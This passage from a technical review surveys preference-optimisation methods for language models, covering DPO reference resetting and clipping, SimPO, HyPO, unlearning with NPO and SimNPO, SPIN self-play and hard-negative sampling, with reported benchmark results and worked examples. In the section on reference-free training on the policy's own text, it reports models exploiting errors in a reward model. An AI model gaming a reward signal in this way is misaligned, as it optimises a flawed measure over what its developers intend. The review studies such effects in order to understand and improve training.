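A better test used Qwen2.5 3B and split UltraFeedback into halves A and B. When the model was trained on A, it scored 11.6 with DPO, 13.9 with a guide trained on A and 12.9 with a guide trained on B. When it was trained on B, it scored 13.9 with DPO, 14.1 with the guide from B and 13.8 with the guide from A. The guide from the same half scored highest both times, as would be expected if guides help by providing information about the particular training pairs, but the three scores for training on B are within 0.3 points of each other.

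### Resetting the reference in newer work

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, from November 2026, proves that two procedures with the same ideal endpoint can take enormously different amounts of time to reach it. It analyses reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own responses and receives a reward for each. Resetting the reference to the latest policy after every round, and solving every round exactly, gives a policy proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{t r/\beta}$ after $t$ rounds. This is the reinforcement-learning counterpart of the $k$-rounds formula.

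With a fixed reference, the final policy can come close to the maximum reward only if the penalty is weak. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a case in which the starting model gives the best response at least about one time in six. Training under a weak penalty first drives that response's probability almost to zero, even as the average reward rises. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the permitted shortfall in reward shrinks. Resetting the reference between rounds allows the penalty to stay strong in every round, and the number of steps then grows only polynomially.

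The theorem does not carry over directly to DPO on fixed pairs. Gradient ascent on average reward can stall far from the maximum because average reward is not a concave function of the policy's scores. The DPO loss is convex for a policy with one adjustable score per response, so it does not have this problem. The theorem supports the general idea that small steps from a moving reference can be easier than one long step, but it doesn't explain the gains from TR-DPO or Pre-DPO.

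*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) uses DPO to teach a different preference in each stage of training, with the model from the end of the previous stage as the reference. The paper describes resetting the reference this way as common practice. Because each stage uses different data, the optimum contains one factor for each dataset, and no single beta could reproduce it.

Other methods replace the responses as well as the reference. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that updating the reference in each round gave clearly better results in mathematics than keeping it fixed. It attributes the difference to the objective, because repeated updates in effect remove the penalty on drift that a fixed reference keeps. The responses also quickly became less varied, as expected when the exponent keeps growing.

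An updated reference can preserve mistakes too. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that training may continue in a biased direction once the reference is no longer a reliable anchor. *ATLAS* (2026) replaces the reference only after comparing the candidate's task scores with those of the current reference on a random sample of recent prompts. This check can catch a bad update that would not show up in the DPO loss, because copying the policy into the reference resets the loss on every pair to $\log 2$, regardless of the policy's quality.

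## Language-model experiments that clip or remove the reference

The DPO loss takes the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses and subtracts the reference margin. Removing the reference from the loss is the same as using a uniform one, because a reference that gives every response the same probability has a margin of zero on every pair.

### What a uniform reference implies

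*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives the reference-free loss from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus. Liu, Liu and Cohan had already linked the loss to this objective. Training still starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint but no longer uses it as the anchor or as the denominator of the density ratio.

A uniform reference gave good results in the three-answer example because all three answers were sensible text. Most strings of tokens are gibberish, and a uniform reference gives them the same probability as fluent answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, strings of the maximum length also outnumber all shorter ones by about 100,000 to one.

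Many reference-free methods divide each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response, $|y|$. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with reward $r$, the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi(y)=\exp\!\left(\frac{|y|\,\bigl(r(y)+c\bigr)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward now sets the average log-probability per token, and $c$ acts as a price on each token. If all rewards were equal, this policy would choose every next token uniformly, including the marker that ends the response. Length normalisation thus changes the implied reference from uniform over responses to uniform over next tokens. Either reference would produce nonsense, so these methods rely on a good starting point and a short training run.

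### SimPO and ORPO

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued for removing the reference because a trained model generates text from its own probabilities, not from a ratio. After DPO training, they found, the policy's average log-probability per token ranked only about half of the training pairs correctly. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for that average, $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ divided by $|y|$. SimPO uses $\beta s_\theta(y)$ as the reward and subtracts a constant margin $\gamma$ from the difference between the two rewards:

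$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)]-\gamma\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The argument is weaker than it looks, because DPO's optimum already describes the policy's own probabilities, with the reference as one factor. Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments with beta also showed that ranking accuracy is a poor guide to quality.

SimPO had higher length-corrected scores than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of Meng and colleagues' main settings. The table shows results for the two Mistral models on which they also tested SimPO with parts removed.

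| Loss | Mistral base | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Without length normalisation, SimPO's reference-free loss did worse than DPO, and the models trained with it wrote long, repetitive text. DPO's ratio partly corrects for length, because a long response has a low probability under both the policy and the reference. SimPO's gain over DPO therefore depends on replacing the reference with length normalisation, not just on removing it.

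ORPO, an earlier reference-free method, combines an imitation term with a comparison of the two responses' odds, computed from their average probability per token. It scored slightly lower than DPO on the same two models. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes SimPO as taking its length normalisation from ORPO and adding the constant margin.

Removing the reference cut training time by roughly 20% and peak memory by about 10%. Storing the reference's log-probabilities before training gives DPO much of the same saving.

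### The margin and the imbalance between responses

Çağatan and Akgün point out that neither length normalisation nor the margin follows from the maximum-entropy derivation. The margin also changes the optimum. Setting $\gamma=1$ raises the optimal gap in implied reward from 1.10 to 1.78 when annotators prefer one response 75% of the time, and from 2.20 to 3.10 when they prefer it 90% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if response A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, then A beats C 90% of the time. With the margin, the first two gaps add up to 3.56, but the optimal gap between A and C is 3.10. No single set of scores fits all three comparisons, so the optimum depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

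According to *ξ-DPO*, normalisation is needed because chosen and rejected responses often differ in length, and without a reference the longer one has a log-probability of larger magnitude. Normalisation corrects this but leaves $\beta$ and $\gamma$ hard to tune. In a test with Pythia-2.8B on pairs with small reward gaps, lowering $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. On pairs with large gaps, and with a larger $\beta$, the same change lowered the win rate from 31.5% to 30.2%.

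The proposed remedy divides the difference between the two average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. For example, averages of −0.9 and −1.1 give 0.2/2.0, or 0.1. Any $\beta$ cancels out, and the result lies between −1 and 1. Training pushes this ratio towards a target, $\xi$, which the developer chooses from the distribution of ratios before training. The chosen responses' reward rose during training and the rejected responses' reward fell. With AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO that adjusts the margin for each pair, both rewards fell.

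### Reference-free training on the policy's own text

SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether its objective also works when the policy generates its own responses. They trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, and a separate reward model scored the summaries. They compared a KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus.

At a learning rate of one millionth, training with a well-tuned KL penalty was stable, but every model trained with the entropy bonus soon began to exploit errors in the reward model. With the bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point even at a twentieth of that rate. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at a tenth of the original rate, but did about as well without the bonus. An entropy bonus can push the policy further from the reference because it grows as the policy's text becomes less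 probable, whereas a KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the reference and pulls it back. Each configuration had only one run, so some of the differences between model sizes may be chance.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO works on fixed data partly because its constant margin substitutes for the reference margin. During DPO training of their smallest model, the reference margin stayed within a narrow range. However, they plotted batch averages, which hide variation between pairs.

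### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, by Yuan, Yu and colleagues, examines that variation. They call a pair pessimistic if the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. On such a pair, the DPO gradient can fade while the policy still prefers the rejected response, a problem they call premature satisfaction.

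In their example, $\beta=1$, the reference margin is −3 and the policy's own margin is −1. The rejected response is about 20 times as likely as the chosen one under the reference, and still 2.7 times as likely under the policy. Because the policy has improved on the reference by 2 nats, DPO gives the pair a weight of $\sigma(-2)=0.119$. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

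$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ref}})]\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\Delta_\theta$ and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ are the two margins. The weight rises to $\sigma(1)=0.731$, about six times as much. When the reference already prefers the chosen response, the loss is the same as DPO's.

The size of the effect depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.01$, which Yuan and colleagues used in their most direct comparison with DPO, the same margins would give weights of 0.495 and 0.502. The margins would have to be a hundred times larger to reproduce the example. Whole responses can have very large margins, since log-probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens.

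About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs were pessimistic even when the reference was a Llama 3 8B model already trained with SimPO. A stronger reference reduces the number of pessimistic pairs but doesn't eliminate them. The 45% figure is based on total log-probabilities, so some of these pairs may be pessimistic only because the chosen response is longer.

### How much of the gain comes from clipping

HyPO's relative improvement over DPO averaged 41.2% across twelve scores (three win rates for each of four models). Across the four length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores alone, it averaged 30%.

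Clipping accounts for only part of this gain. The full method also uses a SimPO-trained reference and requires an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair. The table separates the effects of these changes on the length-corrected score of the Llama 3 8B base model.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO | 24.3 |
| DPO plus imitation of the chosen responses | 26.1 |
| HyPO, clipping only | 28.8 |
| HyPO with the extra margin | 29.3 |
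| SimPO | 30.7 |
| TR-DPO | 31.8 |
| HyPO with the SimPO-trained reference | 33.2 |
| HyPO with both additions | 34.7 |

The fairest test of clipping compares the runs that scored 24.3 and 28.8, because they had the same starting checkpoint, reference, $\beta$ and learning rate. Clipping also raised the share of held-out pairs on which the policy preferred the chosen response, from 55.9% to 60.4%. That is a substantial gain for a one-line change that adds almost no training time, but clipping alone scored lower than SimPO or TR-DPO. The better reference contributed about as much as the clipping. The ablation has no run of ordinary DPO with that reference, so it is unclear how much the effect of each change depends on the other.

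The full method also beat DPO on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, on Qwen2.5 7B and on a different preference dataset. Its average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics was similar to DPO's or slightly higher. On the Llama base model, however, it scored 49.7 on school mathematics word problems, compared with 54.7 for DPO.

Yuan and colleagues warn that HyPO may amplify label noise. If an annotator mislabels a pair that the reference ranks correctly, DPO soon reduces the pair's weight, while HyPO keeps pushing the policy towards the wrong answer.

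### What the clipped loss aims at

DPO's reference margin is the difference between two scores, so it changes sign when the labels are swapped, but HyPO's clipped margin does not. If the reference scores response $a$ higher than $b$ by $m$ nats, HyPO subtracts $m$ when the annotator chooses $a$ and zero when the annotator chooses $b$.

If annotators are evenly split, these two cases balance when the policy prefers $a$ by $m/2$ nats, for any $\beta$. If they were evenly split on every pair, DPO would keep the policy equal to the reference, a reference-free loss would make it uniform, and HyPO would make its probabilities proportional to the square roots of the reference's.

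When annotators choose one answer in a pair more often than the other, the result moves closer to that of one of the other two losses. For example, suppose the "mostly bad" reference gives the good, middling and bad answers probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, and annotators prefer good to middling and middling to bad by 6 to 1, and good to bad by 36 to 1. If all three pairs are equally common and $\beta=1$, the optimal policies are as follows.

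| Loss | Good | Middling | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| HyPO | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| No reference | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

HyPO largely keeps the reference's preference when the labels support it and nearly ignores it when they contradict it. If the reference favoured the good answer over the middling one by 2 to 1 and the annotators did so by 6 to 1, the target odds would be 12 to 1 under DPO, about 11 to 1 under HyPO and 6 to 1 under the reference-free loss. The reference therefore isn't a prior in the usual sense, because the influence of a usual prior doesn't depend on whether the evidence agrees with it.

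HyPO's optimum also has no general formula like DPO's. In the table's example, fitting the comparison of good with bad requires odds of 35 to 1, but fitting the other two comparisons requires odds of about 5.1 to 1 each, which multiply to only 26 to 1. No policy can fit all three, even though these annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the optimum is a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears. As with Pre-DPO, the benefit in the experiments probably comes from the pairs that HyPO emphasises before training stops.

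### Unlearning, where the bad outputs are given

In machine unlearning, a developer wants a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain data, such as private records. These data are the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. The developer therefore knows exactly which outputs are bad, and the reference is the model before unlearning, which learned from both sets.

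Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response with no chosen partner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Bigr)\right].$$

The weight on each forget answer starts at one and falls as the answer becomes less likely than under the reference. This makes the updates smaller than those produced by reversing the training gradient, which can ruin the model. Developers usually also add an ordinary training loss on the retain set.

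Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Simplicity Prevails* that the reference makes forgetting uneven. NPO weights each answer by how far its probability has fallen relative to the reference, regardless of how likely the answer still is. If a memorised answer falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and a barely known one from 0.01 to 0.005, both get the same weight. Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces the log-ratio with SimPO's length-normalised log-probability. With $\beta=2.5$, an answer whose tokens have an average probability of 0.99 starts with about three times the weight of an equally long answer whose tokens average 0.5.

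On TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 fictitious authors, NPO forgot long answers better than short ones. Forget quality, the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, was 0.81 for the longer half and 0.58 for the shorter half. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models. Over the whole forget set, SimNPO scored 0.99 and NPO 0.79. This gap is only weak evidence that SimNPO is better, because neither value indicates a detectable difference from retraining. The gap was clearer on a benchmark for unlearning the text of books, where SimNPO kept 48.3 points of knowledge about the retained material, compared with 23.7 for NPO and 67.0 before unlearning.

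It isn't clear that the reference causes the difference between short and long answers. SimNPO both removes the reference and normalises by length, and the normalisation alone could explain the difference. Without it, a long answer gets a larger update at the same weight because it contributes more tokens to the gradient. Fan and colleagues found that dividing the gradient by length helped even in a simpler method with no reference. Their main comparisons don't include NPO with length normalisation, which would separate the two effects.

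The reference also does not determine where the forget loss is lowest. Both losses keep falling as the forget answer's probability approaches zero, and neither specifies what the model should say instead. The differences arise from the order and speed of forgetting, and from when training stops.

### Later tests of NPO and SimNPO

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on ten measures in *OpenUnlearning* and ranked SimNPO first, though they caution that the ranking procedure has limitations. But *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original model and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss. It attributes this to SimNPO having no term that limits the drift.

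Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran a further test in *Temper-Then-Tilt*. They tuned each method on TOFU, mainly for forget quality, and averaged the results of five runs with Llama 3.1 8B. Retained quality in the table measures how closely the model's answers to other questions match the correct ones.

| Method | Forget quality, 5% of authors | Retained quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% of authors | Retained quality, 10% |
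|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Temper-then-tilt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

SimNPO kept more of the model's quality in both tasks but forgot better only in the larger one. Its advantage seems real but depends on the task and the tuning. Neither method has replaced the other. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) still includes both among its eleven baselines.

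### Weakening the reference without removing it

Temper-then-tilt treats unlearning as density-ratio estimation. It assumes, plausibly, that the original model is a weighted average of the retain and forget distributions, since the model was trained on both sets. A classifier estimates the chance that an output belongs to the retain set, and multiplying the original model's probabilities by that chance should recover the retain distribution. The original model is therefore the correct distribution to multiply by, even though it isn't the distribution of bad outputs.

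A small classifier error can leave a memorised answer with a sizeable probability. Suppose the original model gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and spreads the rest evenly over 100 harmless answers. If the classifier gives the memorised answer a 1% chance of belonging to the retain set, instead of zero, and gives each harmless answer a 100% chance, the corrected model still produces the memorised answer 8% of the time. Block and colleagues therefore first flatten the original distribution by raising its probabilities to the power $1/T$, with $T$ above one. At $T=2$, the corrected model produces the memorised answer only 0.3% of the time.

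The square root at $T=2$ produces the same flattening as HyPO when annotators are evenly split. It also flattens the probabilities of answers the model should keep. In the 5% task, the average length-adjusted probability of correct retained answers fell from 0.99 to 0.42, but the overlap between the model's generated answers and the correct text fell only from 0.995 to 0.983.

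## Language-model experiments that change the rejected outputs

A developer can make the rejected distribution match the reference without touching the reference, by sampling the rejected responses from it.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, proposed a method of this kind called SPIN for developers who have demonstrations (prompts with good example answers) but no preference labels. For each prompt, the demonstration is the chosen response, and a fresh sample from the current model is the rejected one. The current model is also the reference. After each round of DPO-style training, the new policy replaces the current model in both roles. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's repeated version of NCE similarly uses each fitted model as the next noise distribution.

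Training stops changing the model once it matches the demonstrations. At that point the chosen and rejected responses have the same distribution, so every pair is as likely as its reverse. If a policy gives the two responses implied rewards that differ by $d$, its average loss over the two orders is $\tfrac12[\ell(d)+\ell(-d)]$. For a convex loss $\ell$ this is at least $\ell(0)$, so leaving all the implied rewards at zero minimizes the loss. Chen, Deng and colleagues also prove that if the model does not match the demonstrations, changing it lowers the loss for some beta.

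With the logistic loss, one exactly solved round turns the model $p_t$ into

$$p_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;p_t(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y)}{p_t(y)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is the formula of Pan and colleagues with a matched reference. Chen, Deng and colleagues take it as confirmation that SPIN converges to the demonstrations. With exact rounds, that holds only for a beta above 0.5. Each round multiplies the log-ratio of model to demonstrations by $1-1/\beta$, apart from a constant, and this factor is −1 at a beta of 0.5 and −9 at 0.1. The table follows a model that starts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a good, a middling and a bad answer, when the demonstrations have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

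| Beta | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31, 0.38, 0.31 | 0.46, 0.36, 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.004 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |

At a beta of 0.5, the second round undoes the first. Real runs probably avoid this because they stop far short of the exact solution. Chen, Deng and colleagues also advise raising beta as the model approaches the demonstrations.

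The SPIN experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Over four rounds with 50,000 prompts, the model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, gaining 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Further supervised fine-tuning gained less than one point. SPIN was about level with a model trained by DPO on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 after one round, and ahead of it after two. From the second round onwards, the training set also kept the previous round's samples, so only about half of the rejected responses came from the reference.

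The demonstrations limit how good the trained model can be, because a model that matches them has nothing more to learn from them. In this experiment, an OpenAI model wrote the demonstrations.

### Why later rounds of SPIN can fail

*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPIN's average score peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. It attributes the fall to the loss becoming constant once the model's samples resemble the demonstrations, which would make every policy optimal. This is true of a single pair of identical responses, and it is true on average of the loss as the paper writes it, which is a difference between two separate losses. But SPIN applies the logistic loss to the difference in rewards, and the average of that loss still rises when a policy moves away from the demonstrations. A likelier cause is that the useful signal fades near the target while the sampling noise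 remains, and a small beta lets the policy move further in response to that noise.

Their remedy is to go back to the original form of NCE, which classifies one response at a time. With one synthetic response per demonstration, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_t(y_w)}\right)-\log\sigma\!\left(-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_t(y_l)}\right).$$

Like NCA, this fixes the level of each implied reward as well as the gap between them. It also has no beta, so a round solved exactly matches the distribution of the demonstrations instead of overshooting it. Either change could explain the stability that Wang and colleagues report. Their largest gains included a rise from 37.68% to 46.02% on school mathematics problems and from 23.63% to 35.90% on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Their method also did better with 50,000 demonstrations than supervised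 fine-tuning did with 200,000.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) keeps a comparison of rewards but adds a second term, the historical advantage, which provides a signal after the comparison's signal has faded. The full method scored 42.56% at iteration 1, while a version without the extra term levelled off at 41.64% by iteration 3. Removing the reference from the reward improved the results at every iteration. This complicates the case for matching, because SPIN's guarantee depends on the sampler being in the denominator.

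### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

SPIN improves the rejected responses as training goes on, so the two responses in a pair become harder to tell apart. Pan and colleagues tested whether such changes matter by varying the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They ran DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, with a beta of 0.1. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected five responses and ranked them with a reward model. The results in the table are averages of three training runs, and the brackets give the mean reward of each group of responses. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.8 on TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common falsehoods.

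| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (−0.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best (−0.9) | Low (−4.9) | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best (−0.9) | Medium (−4.2) | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best (−0.9) | High (−3.2) | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| High (−3.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Medium (−4.2) | Worst (−8.5) | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Low (−4.9) | Worst (−8.5) | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Changing the chosen responses moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, and changing the rejected ones moved it by 2.9. Per unit of reward, the chosen responses had about five times the effect. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, at 6.1 points for the chosen responses and 3.6 for the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected responses matters little and report no consistent trend. On UltraFeedback, however, scores on AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and the knowledge test MMLU fell at every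 step as the rejected responses improved, though there was no clear trend on a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts.

Better chosen responses also widen the gap to the rejected ones, so this comparison mixes two causes, which other runs separate. With the same rejected responses, raising the mean reward of the chosen ones by about 0.6 improved the AlpacaEval 2 score from 28.4 to 31.6. With the same chosen responses, lowering the mean reward of the rejected ones by 1.6 raised the score from 31.6 to 33.0. In another pair of runs that shared chosen responses, lowering the mean reward of the rejected ones by about 3.2 raised the score by only 0.8 points.

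### A denominator that seems not to matter

These results are hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' own formula, which divides the preferred distribution by the rejected one. Halving an output's probability under the rejected distribution has the same effect on the ratio as doubling its probability under the preferred one.

Two rejected distributions that differ a great deal where the preferred distribution is small can still give similar policies, as Pan and colleagues argue, but they can also give very different ones. Suppose the preferred distribution gives a good answer, a middling answer and two bad answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. If the rejected distribution gives them 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the good answer has by far the highest ratio of preferred to rejected probability, 6. If it gives them 0.1, 0.3, 0.595 and 0.005, the last bad answer has a ratio of 10. With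 a uniform reference and a beta of 0.1, that answer becomes 165 times as likely as the good one, although the two rejected distributions differ only on the bad answers.

However, the formula does not describe their data well. It assumes that a label records which distribution a response came from, but here a reward model compared responses to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring response in each pair was preferred whichever group it came from. The optimum then does not depend on the rejected distribution, as is also the case with Bradley-Terry annotators.

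By the same reasoning, the source of the chosen responses shouldn't matter either, but it made a large difference. Neither formula explains this asymmetry between chosen and rejected responses, so it presumably arises from limited training and from how the network generalises. A good response gives the model an example to move towards, while a bad one rules out only one of many ways to answer badly, and the probability it loses could go to any other response.

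### Rejected responses from the current policy

There is one setting in which Pan and colleagues can show why the rejected responses matter so little. The chosen responses stay fixed, while the rejected ones come from the policy as it trains. The DPO gradient on a pair is a weight times

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l).$$

Because the policy's probabilities sum to one, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$ averages to zero over samples from the policy. At a small beta, the weight on every pair is close to one half, so the rejected term averages to nearly zero when the rejected responses are sampled from the policy. The update is then nearly the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference.

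Online DPO and continued supervised fine-tuning performed similarly in the experiment. On UltraFeedback, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and continued supervised fine-tuning scored 35.8. The difference was less than one point on the other four benchmarks.

The approximation requires a small beta, but the point where training settles can be found for any beta. Putting the policy in place of the rejected distribution in the general formula and solving gives

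$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_w(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}.$$

When the rejected responses are continually refreshed and beta is 0.1, the policy settles very close to the preferred distribution. For example, if the preferred distribution over three answers is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the reference is uniform, the policy settles at 0.58, 0.31 and 0.11. If the rejected responses were instead a fixed set drawn from the same uniform reference, the policy would give the most preferred answer 99.9% of the time. Refreshing the rejected responses removes most of the overshoot that a small beta causes, even though the reference matches them only at the start.

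Using a smaller share of the model's own text also helped. When Pan and colleagues built 10% of the pairs with samples from the starting model, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with the best chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poorer ones. TruthfulQA fell by about two points with the best chosen responses. The main text describes the new samples as rejected responses, but in the appendix's algorithm, the best of eight samples replaces the existing chosen response whenever it scores higher. Some of the gain may come from these better chosen responses.

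### Hard negatives

Chen, Liu and colleagues used their derivation of DPO to justify hard negatives. During training, their Monte-Carlo preference optimisation (MC-PO) method selects rejected responses that the current policy distinguishes poorly from good ones. They published the final version of their paper in March 2026.

Their derivation treats DPO as an approximation to maximum likelihood for a distribution $p_\theta(y)\propto\mu(y)\,e^{h(y)}$, where $\mu$ supplies the candidate responses and $h$ is the implied reward. The exact gradient of the negative log-likelihood is

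$$-\nabla h(y_w)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[\nabla h(y)\bigr].$$

The second term comes from the normalising constant, and estimating it requires samples from $p_\theta$. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, obtains approximate samples with little compute by starting a random walk at a real data point and running it for a few steps, often only one. The rejected response in DPO serves as such a sample, so it should ideally have a high implied reward, because $p_\theta$ favours responses that do.

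If the candidates come from the reference and beta is one, $p_\theta$ is the policy. The ideal rejected response is then a fresh sample from the policy, and the second term averages to zero. Pan and colleagues arrived at supervised fine-tuning in the same way.

MC-PO needs several inferior responses to each prompt. At every training step it samples one with probability proportional to $e^{h(y)}$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so at first all the candidates are equally likely to be picked. Later, at a beta of 0.1, a candidate whose log-ratio of policy to reference is 20 nats higher than another's is 7.4 times as likely to be picked.

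The selected response then goes into the ordinary DPO loss, which already gives more weight to pairs with a hard negative, so hard negatives are favoured twice. When labels record the source and there are many candidates, the rejected distribution approaches $\mu e^{h}$. At the optimum, $h$ is then half its usual size, $\tfrac12\log(\pi_w/\mu)$ plus a constant. In that idealised case, MC-PO has the same optimum as ordinary DPO with beta doubled.

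The 2025 preprint by Chen, Liu and colleagues reports win rates against GPT-4 for three models, averaged over three runs. The first two models were trained on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses from different models for each prompt, while the third was trained on its own responses.

| Model | DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | DPO, Arena-Hard | MC-PO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
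| Mistral 7B | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

MC-PO's gain over DPO was between one and four points on the two Llama models. The size of the gain on Mistral is very uncertain because DPO varied so much between runs. MC-PO's consistency between runs may be as useful as its higher average. A variant that always picked the easiest candidate did worse and varied more. Pairing each chosen response with all of its inferior ones did not help ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, where it scored 59.6 and took four times as long to train. MC-PO takes about 30% longer than DPO.

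Another test suggests more strongly that the choice of rejected responses matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues made a faulty copy of each chosen response by swapping two of its tokens. When DPO used these copies as the rejected responses, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1%. Adding them to the pool from which DPO drew rejected responses at random lowered its win rate from 33.7% to 23.6%, and MC-PO's win rate fell from 35.8% to 29.0%. A near-copy shares almost all its text with the chosen response, so lowering its probability tends to lower the chosen response's probability too.

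Pan and colleagues tested nothing so extreme, because all their rejected responses were complete answers to the prompt. Within that range, both groups found effects of a few points, but in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues got slightly better results on UltraFeedback with the worst rejected responses, whereas MC-PO did worse when Chen, Liu and colleagues removed the better candidates from its pool. The two groups also measured quality differently, and a response with a low reward-model score can still be one that the policy is likely to write.

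### Probability that moves to unseen outputs

*Rethinking DPO* examines how the rejected response can come to dominate the loss. Suppose the reference gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 gains only 0.92 nats, while cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.01 gains 2.3 nats, and cutting it further gains more without limit. This asymmetry helps explain how both responses can lose probability to text outside the pair.

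This happened in the study's small network, which had four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which appeared in no pair. DPO raised the probability of some of these unseen responses. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, trained with DPO for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the preferred and rejected responses both lost probability, and the rejected ones lost more.

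In the second result, the fall in the sum is a problem only if sensible responses in general lose probability to poor ones. A response of several hundred tokens has a negligible probability even before training, so nearly all the probability was already on responses outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* says that similar responses probably lose probability too, but does not measure this directly. The training was also far longer than usual.

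The proposed remedy, bounded DPO, changes how the loss treats the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability of that response with a mixture,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l).$$

At $\lambda=0.5$ the mixture cannot fall below half the reference's probability, so the most a policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Any further improvement must come from raising the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, the loss is now lowest when the policy gives the chosen response probability 1. If the loss never rises during training, the chosen response keeps at least half its original probability.

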